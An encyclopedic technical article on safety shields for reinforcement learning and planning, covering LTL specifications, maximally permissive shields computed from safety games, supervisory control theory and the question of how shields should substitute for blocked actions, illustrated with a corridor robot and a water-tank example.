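# Permissiveness of safety shields in reinforcement learning and robot planning

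## What is a safety shield, and when is it permissive?

A safety shield restricts or replaces a decision-making program's actions as it runs so that the program's behaviour satisfies a stated specification. The program may control traffic lights, fly a drone using what it learned by trial and error, or carry out a language model's plans on a robot. A shield can work without information about how the program reaches its decisions, but it needs the specification and a model of the world good enough to work out which actions could lead to a violation.

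Safety shields originated in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small second circuit to circuits too complex to verify in full, to correct the output when a critical property would otherwise be violated. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to programs that learn. Both papers require a shield to enforce the specified property and otherwise leave the system alone as far as possible. They call the second requirement minimum interference. Many later authors call it maximal permissiveness, though it is open to dispute whether the two terms mean quite the same thing.

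### An agent in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, based on what has happened so far. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

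In a small example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, with an open stairwell beyond cell 5. At each step it can choose "west", "stop" or "east". It starts in cell 1, against a wall, and earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 4, where it has a door to watch. The floor in cells 1 to 4 is dry and level, and actions there always have their intended effect. Cell 5 is a wet ramp, where "east" always sends the robot down the stairs and "west" and "stop" each do so with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the door and waiting there earns a discounted return of 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1, the most any policy can earn.

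This corridor is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Choosing "west" in cell 5 leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and to the stairwell with probability 0.1, regardless of how the robot reached cell 5.

A learning robot finds out what actions do by trying them, so it will eventually try the ramp unless something prevents it. Penalizing falls helps, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, points out that reinforcement learning gives no guarantee against unsafe actions during or after training.

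### Writing the rule down

Shield designers usually state the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators for time: G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The robot's safety rule is

G ¬stairs

which reads aloud as "always, the robot is not on the stairs". A second formula, F door, reads "eventually, the robot is at the door". Alshiekh and colleagues give a slightly richer one for a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often:

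G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

That is, whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that. With one step per second, a valve that closes stays closed for at least three seconds.

The stairs rule and the valve rule are safety properties, and F door is a liveness property. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, defines both exactly. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run. It is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, one fall permanently violates G ¬stairs, but a robot that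 has waited in cell 1 for any finite time could still go to the door and satisfy F door.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* correctly classifies "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" as a safety requirement, even though it asks for something good to happen, as liveness requirements do. If the drone hasn't arrived after 30 minutes, nothing can undo the violation. Many sensible requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property, and the combination can be neither type, as in "Never on the stairs, and eventually at the door."

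Shields mostly enforce safety properties because these have a last moment at which stepping in still works. Suppose the rule were instead F door (eventually reach the door) and the robot were lingering in cell 2. Any particular moment may be too early for the shield to push it east, since the robot might have gone by itself a step later. Still, Ligatti and colleagues proved that a run-time monitor that can insert and suppress actions can enforce some liveness properties, contrary to a common belief in computer security that monitors enforce only safety.

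### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act at two points. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses; in cell 4 the list might be "west" and "stop". A post-shield lets the agent choose from everything, checks the choice, and either passes it on or executes something else. (Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding.)

Pre-shields and post-shields differ in what the agent gets to learn from. With a pre-shield, the action the agent picks is the one executed, and the reward belongs to that action. With a post-shield, the executed action can differ from the one the agent picked. For example, the robot in cell 4 might propose "east" and the shield might execute "stop" instead, giving a reward of 1 because the robot is still at the door. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from this. It can record a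 punishment for "east", or it can credit "east" with the reward of 1. Under the second scheme, the robot may well learn that "east" is an excellent action in cell 4, which is harmless as long as the shield stays in place. Under the first scheme, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in either case.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input, and several popular algorithms have "masked" versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one with a finished policy that no longer learns.

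The distinction between pre-shields and post-shields hardly matters for permissiveness, because each kind can be converted into the other. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) build a pre-shield from a post-shield by listing exactly the choices that the post-shield leaves unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires choosing what to execute in place of a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any fixed safe action, or the safe action that the agent ranks highest. Two post-shields can block the same proposals but lead to different behavior. In cell 4, for example, replacing "east" with "stop" keeps the robot at the door, while replacing it with "west" sends the robot away from its reward.

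### Three shields for one corridor

Here are three shields for the rule G ¬stairs, written as lists of the actions that each allows.

| Cell | Stop-only shield | Permissive shield | Late shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | west, stop, east | west, stop, east |
| 2 | stop | west, stop, east | west, stop, east |
| 3 | stop | west, stop, east | west, stop, east |
| 4 (door) | stop | west, stop | west, stop, east |
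| 5 (wet ramp) | never reached | never reached | west, stop |

The stop-only shield is safe because a robot that never leaves cell 1 never falls. It must still permit "stop", since *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) requires a sound shield to always permit at least one action. Without that condition, a shield could forbid every action and count as safe because no run could start.

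The permissive shield blocks a single action, "east" in cell 4, which would take the robot onto the ramp in cell 5. No action on the ramp rules out a slide, so the step onto it is the last one the shield can usefully prevent. In the terms of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the stairwell is an unsafe state, where the violation has happened, and cell 5 is a dangerous state, from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. Cells 1 to 4 make up the winning region, the states from which the agent can keep satisfying the rule whatever the environment does. In larger models, an algorithm finds this region by working backwards from the unsafe states. A classical shield treats the environment as an opponent, so a one-in-ten chance of a slide counts the same as one in a million.

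The late shield blocks only "east" in cell 5, the one action that is certain to end on the stairs. It still lets the robot walk onto the ramp, where the robot may slide whichever of its two remaining actions it takes. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Cano and colleagues use the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. A shield that is given only the car's current position cannot distinguish these two situations. Their shields therefore store enough past positions to recover the speed.

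A careful designer can also end up with the late shield by using the wrong model. Shields are built from an abstraction, a simplified model of the world. If that model leaves out the water on the ramp, the only action in it that leads to the stairs is "east" in cell 5. The late shield is then exactly right for the model, but the robot still falls.

Heck and colleagues give definitions that distinguish the three cases. They treat a shield as a function that turns one policy into another, and say that it *allows* a policy if it leaves that policy unchanged. A shield has strong safety if it makes every policy safe, and strong permissiveness if it allows every safe policy. The stop-only shield has strong safety but not strong permissiveness, because it turns the safe policy "walk to the door and wait" into "stand in cell 1". The permissive shield has both. For rules that tolerate no risk, a shield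 with both properties exists whenever the rule is enforceable in the model.

The late shield lacks strong safety, but it meets the literal definition of strong permissiveness, because a safe policy never enters the ramp and so never runs into the shield's one prohibition. Having no shield at all also meets that definition. Cano and colleagues avoid this odd result by calling a strategy "maximally permissive" only if it enforces the rule and includes every other strategy that does. This is the useful sense of the term, and only the middle column of the table satisfies it.

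### Why safety alone cannot rank shields

Bloem and colleagues saw early on that the safety requirement alone is too easy to meet. Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time; both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches; and both have red for an interval before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that always keeps both lights red obeys all three. Bloem and colleagues explicitly rule out this shield because the original controller also does useful things that the rules don't mention, such as letting traffic through.

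A system that does nothing satisfies many safety properties, but not all of them. Standing still is harmless in the corridor and at the crossing. The water tank, however, must neither overflow nor run dry, and water leaves it at up to one litre a second, so a shield that kept the valve shut permanently would soon let it run dry. The software newsletter Computer Things is therefore nearly right when it says that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties.

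If a safety rule can be enforced at all, a shield can enforce it by allowing only one suitable action in each state and forbidding the rest. In the tank example, this shield would open the valve when the water is low and close it when the water is high, whatever the learner proposed. The shield is then a complete controller, and the agent has no effect on what happens.

Many different shields are safe in the corridor. Suppose a pre-shield gives a fixed, non-empty list of allowed actions for each of cells 1 to 4 and must keep the robot off the stairs from whichever of those cells it starts in. There are seven possible lists for each of the first three cells and three for cell 4, where the shield must block "east", which makes 7 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 1,029 shields. All of them are equally safe. With 837 of them, however, a robot that starts in cell 1 can never reach the door, so its return is zero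 however well it learns. One such shield allows every action in cells 1 and 2 but blocks "east" in cell 3, and that one block is enough to keep the robot from the door. Blocking an action that would have satisfied the specification, as this shield does, is called over-blocking.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists permissiveness among the general characteristics of shields, meaning that safe actions go through and an agent that attempts nothing unsafe behaves as if there were no shield. This is true of shields computed by solving for the whole winning region, but not of all shields, as the other 1,028 show.

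Of the 1,029 shields, 128 still let the robot earn the full 8.1, but the designer usually does not know which 128 they are. Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to enforce the rule and the learner to handle performance, so the shield's designer may not know where the reward lies. If the door moves to cell 2, or the robot is rewarded for pacing up and down, a different set of shields becomes good enough. A designer therefore has reason to insist on the most permissive shield, which allows every safe policy and so always allows the best one, whatever the reward turns out to be.

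## How is the most permissive shield computed?

In the corridor, the most permissive shield is easy to find by eye because only one step is dangerous, but most models are too large for that. Alshiekh and colleagues give a procedure that works for any safety property and any finite model. It combines the property and the model into a game between the agent and an opponent who controls everything else. It then finds the positions from which the agent can play forever without losing, and allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in those positions.

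Their running example is the hot-water tank with the delicate inlet valve. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. People draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the controller cannot influence how much. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. To the LTL formula already given for a valve that closes, the specification adds three more, and all four must hold:

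G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that isn't known in advance. The agent has to learn to save energy, but the shield's designer can ignore the heater.

### Two automata

The first step is to translate the specification into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one observation and one action at each time step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. The corridor rule G ¬stairs needs only two states, "has not fallen" and "has fallen". The tank needs more, because the valve's allowed actions depend on the last few seconds. Six states besides the error state are enough: closed with two more seconds to hold, closed with one more second to hold, closed and free to switch, and the same three for an open valve. The automaton enters the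 error state if the valve opens while it still has to stay closed, or if the level is below 1 litre or above 99. Known algorithms translate any LTL safety formula into such an automaton, so the designer only has to write the formula.

The second automaton is the abstraction, which describes how the surroundings can behave. In whole litres, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 in a second when the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 when it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative. It must accept every sequence of observations and actions that the real process can produce, and may accept others that never happen. A finite abstraction can therefore cover an MDP with infinitely many states or unknown probabilities. A sequence that the abstraction rules out, such as a jump from 50 to 90 litres in one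 second, sends it into its own error state.

### The game

The next step is to run the two automata side by side. A position in the game consists of the state of the specification automaton and the state of the abstraction. For the tank, the first is how long the valve still has to hold its setting, and the second is how much water there is. In each round the opponent picks the observation, the agent picks an action, and both automata move.

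The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state while the abstraction has not reached its own. If the abstraction reaches its error state first, the agent wins. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all these winning positions into a single "paradise state". They count as wins because the shield has to work only in surroundings that fit the model, and such a position arises only when the real tank has done something the model rules out. Every action counts as safe from the paradise state onwards, so a shield built this way stops blocking anything once an observation has contradicted its model.

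With all error positions merged into one and all paradise positions into another, the game for the tank has 602 states.

### Working backwards

To find the winning region W, the algorithm starts with the set of all positions in which nothing has gone wrong yet. It then removes every position where the agent is stuck, meaning that whatever action the agent takes, the opponent has a reply that leads out of the current set. Removing these positions may leave the agent stuck somewhere else, so the algorithm repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining positions are W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states until there are no more to add.

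One can do this by hand for the tank. Counting in whole litres, there are 6 × 99 = 594 positions with a water level between 1 and 99.

The first pass removes six of these positions. In two of them, 1 litre is left and the valve has to stay closed for one or two more seconds, so someone may draw that litre and the controller can't prevent it. In the other four, the level is 98 or 99 litres and the valve has to stay open for one or two more seconds, so 2 litres may come in while nobody draws any, and the tank would overflow.

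The second pass removes three more positions, because each may lead to one that the first pass removed. If the valve must stay closed for two more seconds and the tank holds 2 litres, the level may fall to 1 litre with one second still to go. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 or 97 litres, it may reach 98 or 99 with one second to go.

A third pass finds no more unsafe positions, so the agent can keep the tank safe from 585 of the 594. This agrees with Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that all but a few states of their game are winning.

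The shield follows directly from W. In symbols, if the game is at position g and the observation is ℓ, the shield allows the set

λ(g, ℓ) = {a : δ(g, ℓ, a) ∈ W}

where δ(g, ℓ, a) is the position that follows when the agent takes action a. A pre-shield hands this set to the agent, and a post-shield checks the agent's choice against it. For a valve that is free to switch, the result is as follows.

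| Valve now | Water level (litres) | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | open, close |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | close |
| Open | 1 to 3 | open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | open, close |
| Open | 98 to 99 | close |

The two thresholds that Alshiekh and colleagues report, 93 and 4, do not appear in the specification. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres arrive each second and nobody draws any water, so the level rises by 6 litres. From 93 litres it reaches at most 99, but from 94 it can reach 100. Closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, during which people may draw up to 3 litres. If the tank starts with 4 litres, at least 1 is left, but if it starts with 3, there may be none. A tank with 1 litre left is still safe if the valve is free to open, since at least 1 litre then flows in each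 second and at most 1 flows out.

The same reasoning gives the thresholds for any holding time. If the valve had to keep each setting for k seconds, the shield would block opening it when the level is above 99 − 2k litres and closing it when the level is below 1 + k litres. With k = 49 a shield still exists, but it lets the valve open only when the tank holds at most one litre. With k = 50 even opening at that level could cause an overflow, so the algorithm removes every position and no shield exists. In that case, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the requirement.

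According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safety, fairness and accountability, the computation needed for the most permissive shield is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second, but games grow quickly. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ joint states, or about ten million. Designers therefore leave anything irrelevant to safety out of the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

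### Why every run is safe

Suppose that the tank starts in the winning region W and behaves as the abstraction allows. The algorithm has removed every position in which the agent is stuck, so each position in W has at least one action that keeps the tank in W whatever the opponent does. The shield's list is therefore never empty, and every action on it leads to a position in W. The rule has not been broken at any position in W. A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and a shielded run never reaches such a step, so it satisfies the specification.

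This argument does not depend on the agent's objective or how much it has learned, so it also holds for an untrained agent that picks actions at random.

### Why every blocked action had to be blocked

Suppose the shield blocks an action because it can lead to a position outside W. The algorithm removed that position in some pass. Whatever the agent does from there, the opponent has a reply that leads to a position removed in an earlier pass, and after finitely many such replies the rule is broken.

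Suppose a tank holds 3 litres, its valve is open and free to switch, and the agent proposes "close". If people draw a litre in each of the next three seconds, the tank runs dry while the valve must still stay closed. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the level might instead stay where it is, but the abstraction also permits the sequence that empties the tank, so the shield must block the action.

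To turn this into a statement about MDPs, they construct a second environment that agrees with everything observed so far and gives equal probability to every next observation the abstraction allows. When the valve is closed in such a tank, the level has an even chance of falling by a litre each second, so closing at 3 litres empties the tank with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. Opening at 94 litres makes it overflow with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. The agent cannot later reduce these risks to zero, because the valve has to hold its setting. A shield that allowed either action would therefore be unsafe in the second tank, and it cannot distinguish the two tanks in time.

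The proof is relative to the abstraction because the second tank is only a possible one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes least among the shields that enforce the specification in *every* environment the abstraction covers. The real environment is one of these, and it may be milder than the worst case. Suppose the pump always delivers exactly 1 litre a second. The level then rises by at most 3 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve is safe up to a level of 96. The shield still blocks it at 94, 95 and 96. A designer who knows about the pump can write the narrower range into the abstraction, and the same algorithm will then put the threshold at 96. If the abstraction instead underestimates the flow, for example because the pump occasionally delivers 3 litres a second, the shield may allow unsafe actions.

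Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, give a shorter proof that uses only the game. Their strategies may allow several moves at each position. A winning strategy never lets the play leave W, because the opponent could then force a loss. So the strategy that allows every move that stays in W contains every winning strategy, and it is itself winning.

One shield can contain all the others because safe controllers can be combined without losing safety. Suppose that one safe controller keeps the tank nearly full and another keeps it nearly empty. A shield can allow, at each position, any move that either controller might make there. An agent can switch between the two as often as it likes and remain safe, because each move leads to a position in W and a safety property requires only that the agent stay in W. This does not work for liveness properties, since an agent that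 is allowed to delay going to the door at every step may never go.

### The least restrictive supervisor

Thirty years before Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents, control engineers had asked for controllers that forbid as little as possible. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied systems that move from state to state as events occur, such as a factory where machines start, finish, break down and return from repair. A controller, which they call a supervisor, watches the events and can disable some of them. It can prevent a machine from starting, for example, but not from breaking down. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, calls events that the supervisor can disable controllable and the others uncontrollable. Uncontrollable events correspond to the opponent's moves in the safety game,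 and disabling an event corresponds to blocking an action.

The specification here is a set of legal event sequences. A subset K is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can take the system from a sequence in K to one outside K. A supervisor can then keep the system within K by disabling only controllable events. Ramadge and Wonham proved that the union of controllable sets is also controllable, so the union of all controllable subsets of the specification is the single largest one. They describe it as the "minimally restrictive" solution. Their algorithm for finding it is also a fixpoint computation, and it finishes after at most mn rounds if the system model has m states and the specification has n.

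In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a short history of the field, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain that researchers wanted the largest set because a supervisor that disables everything it can will often satisfy the specification trivially, like traffic lights that stay red forever. They also recall that, at first, computer scientists found the automata trivial, control engineers found them impractical, and the main paper was accepted only by the third journal.

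The survey illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The rooms have one-way doors, each for one of the two animals, and the supervisor can shut all of them except one of the cat's. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms, and they should otherwise have as much freedom as possible. The computed supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the mouse has to stay in room 4 while the cat roams the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the cat has to stay in room 2 while the mouse moves between rooms 0, 3 and 4. A supervisor with only two states is enough.

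### Permissive strategies for a learning robot

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, combined this line of work with reinforcement learning. They seek a strategy that satisfies an LTL specification against any opponent and maximizes reward when the reward function is unknown beforehand. They first compute a strategy that allows many moves and is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, then let a learning algorithm choose among those moves.

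How good the final strategy can be depends on which runs the first stage permits, so Wen and colleagues define two grades of permissiveness. One strategy *includes* another if it permits every run that the other permits. A winning strategy is *permissive* if it includes all winning strategies without memory. It is *maximally permissive*, as before, if it includes all winning strategies, with or without memory. The maximally permissive strategy is unique, because any two would include each other and so permit the same runs.

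Bernet and colleagues showed that a maximally permissive strategy always exists if the specification is a safety formula. The exact condition is slightly weaker. The specification must be what Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, call a reactive safety property, meaning that it amounts to a safety property given which events the system controls and which it does not. Their example is a coffee machine that must either signal a failure immediately or eventually brew coffee after someone presses the coffee button, and must never brew again after someone presses the emergency button. The first rule puts no limit on how long the brewing may take, so the two rules together are not a safety property. But someone might press the emergency button before the coffee is brewed, and the machine could then no longer obey both rules. The only way to be sure of obeying both is to signal a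 failure immediately after every request, and that requirement is a safety property.

Wen and colleagues also show that for general safety formulas, the computation time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as it can for full LTL. The backward search takes time linear in the size of the game, but a short formula can produce a huge game. The computation time is linear in the size of both the formula and the game if the formula consists of a condition on the start and a condition that always relates the present step to the next one. For formulas of this form, they prove that the two stages together yield a strategy with the highest worst-case discounted reward among all strategies that satisfy the formula. They consider the worst case because the opponent may be hostile.

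In their first experiment, two robots take turns on a square grid. One must always move to a neighbouring cell. The other, which the algorithm controls, may move or stay and has to avoid a collision. On a 4-by-4 grid, the maximally permissive strategy took 0.21 seconds to compute and allowed 432 positions. In 240 of these it is the controlled robot's turn, which covers every way of placing two robots in different cells (16 × 15). In the other 192 it is the other robot's turn, and 192 is exactly the number of those placements where the robots are not next to each other. The strategy is therefore a single rule that the controlled robot must never end its turn next to the other robot, which could then move into its cell. On a 10-by-10 grid, the strategy took 300 seconds to compute and allowed 19,440 positions.

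The controlled robot earned a reward of 1 whenever it stood diagonally to the other robot, with a discount factor of 0.9. Learning on the 4-by-4 grid produced values of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, depending on how many steps away the nearest diagonal position was. These are the highest values any strategy could reach, so the ban on collisions did not reduce the value the robot could achieve.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues measured how permissiveness affects reward and learning time. The robot had to keep returning to either of two corner cells of a 3-by-3 grid, and they turned this into a safety rule by adding a counter that limited the number of moves between visits. A higher limit permits everything that a lower one does, and more. Raising the limit from 4 to 20 increased the best learned reward from 8.09 to 9.86, close to the ceiling of 10, because the more permissive strategy allowed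 better behaviour. Learning time also rose, from about 10 seconds to 276, because the learner had more possible behaviour to search through.

The procedure of Wen and colleagues has a practical limit that led to the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues. Its agent learns on the game itself, and the procedure does not work with function approximation, where a neural network or similar model, rather than a table with an entry for each state, estimates the value of an action. Alshiekh and colleagues use the game only for the shield, so the game needs to contain only what matters for safety, and the agent can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiment with the Atari submarine game Seaquest, a neural network learned from images of the screen, while the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board.

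## Is a minimally interfering shield the same as a maximally permissive one?

A post-shield decides which of the agent's actions to block and what to execute instead. "Maximally permissive" refers to the first decision, since it compares shields by the set of policies they leave unchanged. "Minimally interfering" can also refer to the second, because the substitute action may be close to what the agent proposed or far from it.

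Heck and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, calling the classical shield "maximally permissive (aka minimally interfering)". They equate strong permissiveness, which requires a shield to allow every safe policy, with the minimum interference of Alshiekh and colleagues. For safety properties, this is correct about which actions the shield blocks, but it doesn't determine what the shield should do after blocking one.

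### When the two terms agree

Leaving every safe policy alone can also keep a shield from being needlessly strict with an unsafe one. In the corridor example, an agent that proposes "east" at every step is unsafe because in cell 4 it proposes to walk onto the ramp. If the shield already blocked "east" in cell 3, it would also change the safe policy "walk to the door and wait", which reaches cell 3 by the same route and proposes "east" there.

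The argument holds for any safety property. If an action keeps the agent in the winning region, some safe policy follows the same history, takes that action and stays safe afterwards. A shield that allows all safe policies therefore cannot block the action, whichever agent proposes it. Conversely, a shield that blocks only unsafe actions never changes a safe policy, because a safe policy never proposes an unsafe action.

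*Towards Responsible AI* turns this into a definition for any kind of rule. A situation is the history so far together with the current observation. The *interference set* of a shield on an agent contains every situation in which the agent might choose an action that the shield would change. A shield is *correct* if every agent satisfies the rule when shielded by it. A correct shield is *minimally correct* if, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield.

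For the agent that always proposes "east", the corridor's permissive shield interferes only in cell 4, and the stop-only shield interferes in cells 1 to 4. The first set of cells is contained in the second. The definition compares these sets and does not count interventions.

The thesis proves three things about a minimally correct shield:

- If it is a pre-shield, it is the only one.
- If it is a post-shield, it is unique "modulo interferences", so any other minimally correct post-shield lets the same actions through but may substitute different ones.
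- It never interferes with an agent that satisfies the rule unaided.

Any two minimally correct shields allow the same actions in every situation. For each agent, each shield's interference set lies inside the other's, so the sets are equal. For any situation and action, there is an agent that proposes only that action there, and the situation belongs to that agent's interference set exactly when the shield changes the action. Equal interference sets therefore mean that the two shields allow the same actions everywhere. A pre-shield consists only of its lists of allowed actions, so the minimally correct pre-shield is unique. Minimally correct post-shields may still differ in which actions they substitute for the ones they block.

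In a safety game that the agent can win, a minimally correct shield always exists. The thesis shows that this is the usual shield, which allows exactly the moves that stay in the winning region, and that it can take replacements for blocked moves from any winning strategy. The same holds when observations reach the agent several steps late, provided the comparison includes only agents and shields with the same delay and the same memory.

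The thesis also fixes a flaw in a 2017 definition, which was based on whether the finished run broke the rule. In the corridor, that definition would require a shield to let the robot onto the wet ramp in runs where it happens not to slide, but no shield has this information when the robot takes the step. Under the newer definition, the shield should block the step because it takes the robot out of the winning region.

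### Rules with no least-interfering shield

Some rules that agents can easily satisfy have no minimally correct shield. The thesis gives an example with one possible observation, two actions *a* and *b*, and the rule that the agent must choose *a* at least once. An agent that always chooses *b* breaks the rule, so a correct shield must eventually replace some *b* with *a*. If it replaces the hundredth *b* in a row, it interferes with an agent that would have chosen *b* a hundred times and then *a*, satisfying the rule unaided. A shield that waits until the two-hundredth *b* leaves this agent alone but interferes with one that would have chosen *a* even later. Waiting longer always allows more correct agents, but a shield that waits forever is not correct, so no correct shield is minimal.

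The rule is a liveness property, like F door in the corridor, and it raises the same problem as the robot that lingers in cell 2. Whatever deadline a shield enforces, it blocks some policies that would satisfy the rule later. A designer who wants a definite answer has to put the deadline into the rule, which turns it into a safety property. A least-interfering shield may also not exist for rules that tolerate some risk, so Heck and colleagues instead use saturated shields, which cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe.

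### The same permissions with different substitutes

Suppose the corridor robot has to lock the door, which takes two consecutive steps in cell 4. The agent is poorly trained and proposes "east" at every step. As before, one post-shield replaces a blocked "east" in cell 4 with "stop", and another replaces it with "west". Neither blocks anything else, so they leave the same policies unchanged, and both are minimally correct.

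With "stop" as the substitute, the robot reaches the door on the third step, stays there and has locked it after the fourth. With "west", it moves back and forth between cells 4 and 3 and never locks the door. Under the original reward of 1 for each step that ends in cell 4, the robot earns the full 8.1 with "stop" and 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … ≈ 4.26 with "west".

The intervention rate, the share of steps at which the shield intervenes, ranks the two shields in the wrong order here. Once the robot has reached the door, the agent keeps proposing "east", so the shield that substitutes "stop" intervenes at every step. The shield that substitutes "west" intervenes only at every second step, but with it the door stays unlocked.

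Whether "stop" or "west" is the better substitute depends on the task. If the robot had to keep cells 3 and 4 swept, the shield that substitutes "west" would happen to do the job, while the other would leave the robot standing in cell 4. The safety rule contains no information about the task, so it can't determine which substitute is better. Alshiekh and colleagues' option of executing the safe action that the agent ranks highest adds some of this information, to the extent that the agent's ranking is good. If the agent is still learning, the choice of substitute also affects what experience it learns from.

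Heck and colleagues note the same gap, since two different shields may allow the same set of policies. They close it by convention. Their shields receive the agent's probabilities for all actions, and when a *canonical* shield steps in, it removes the unsafe actions and rescales the rest. If the robot in cell 4 proposes "east" with probability 0.5, "stop" with 0.3 and "west" with 0.2, the shield executes "stop" with probability 0.6 and "west" with 0.4. If the agent puts all its probability on "east", nothing is left to rescale, and the shield picks evenly among the safe actions. The robot that always proposes "east" would then lock the door eventually, but after reaching the door it would need three more steps on average, when one is enough.

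With this convention, and a similar one for situations that cannot arise, a set of allowed policies determines exactly one canonical shield. This is convenient for proofs, but the convention is also unrelated to the task.

### Recovering after a correction

The choice of substitute output mattered for another reason in the first shields, which were designed for hardware. The shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs, but the circuit gets no signal that a correction was made. It continues as if its own output had taken effect, so one correction can make the next one necessary.

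Two shields that let the same outputs through can interfere by different amounts, as at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller switches straight to green for the highway, skipping the interval in which both roads have red. (Bloem and colleagues planted this bug in a controller for their experiments.) The shield can legally substitute either of two outputs. If it gives both roads red, the controller's next output, green for the highway, is legal, and the shield can pass it on. If it leaves the farm road on green, the next output is illegal again, and a shield that always chose this substitute would hold up the highway for as long as the controller kept outputting green for it.

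Bloem and colleagues exclude the second shield by limiting how long a deviation may last. A *k-stabilizing* shield may not deviate until the design (the circuit it protects) produces an output after which a violation could become unavoidable. It may then deviate for at most k consecutive steps, counting the current one, before it must pass on the design's outputs again. With k = 1, the shield at the crossing must give both roads red.

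To apply this limit, the shield needs an assumption about which output was intended. Bloem and colleagues chose a lenient one. After an illegal output, the shield assumes that any of the legal outputs may have been intended and keeps track of all of them at once. If the farm road has green and the controller turns both roads green, the intended output may have been to keep the farm road on green or to give both roads red. The next output counts as a new error only if it is illegal in both cases. Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation, and the bound on the computation time grows exponentially with the number of states in the automaton for the rules. For the crossing, however, the tool found a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. The tool starts with k = 1 and raises k by one whenever no shield exists.

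The k steps form a recovery period, and the limit assumes that errors are rare. If the design makes a second error during this period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its deviations small. A shield that kept both roads on red forever after two errors in quick succession would therefore meet the definition, although Bloem and colleagues introduced minimum interference partly to exclude that behaviour. A 1-stabilizing shield avoids this problem because its recovery period ends before the design can make a second error. For larger k, Bloem and colleagues offer a variant that restarts the recovery period after each error, but such a shield is less likely to exist.

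### When the shield cannot promise to recover

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a task that has no k-stabilizing shield for any k. A human operator gives a drone high-level orders, planning software turns them into a sequence of waypoints, and a shield checks each waypoint. Among other rules, the drone may fly only between connected waypoints, must leave a restricted zone within two time steps, and must return to its landing site within ten steps once its battery is low.

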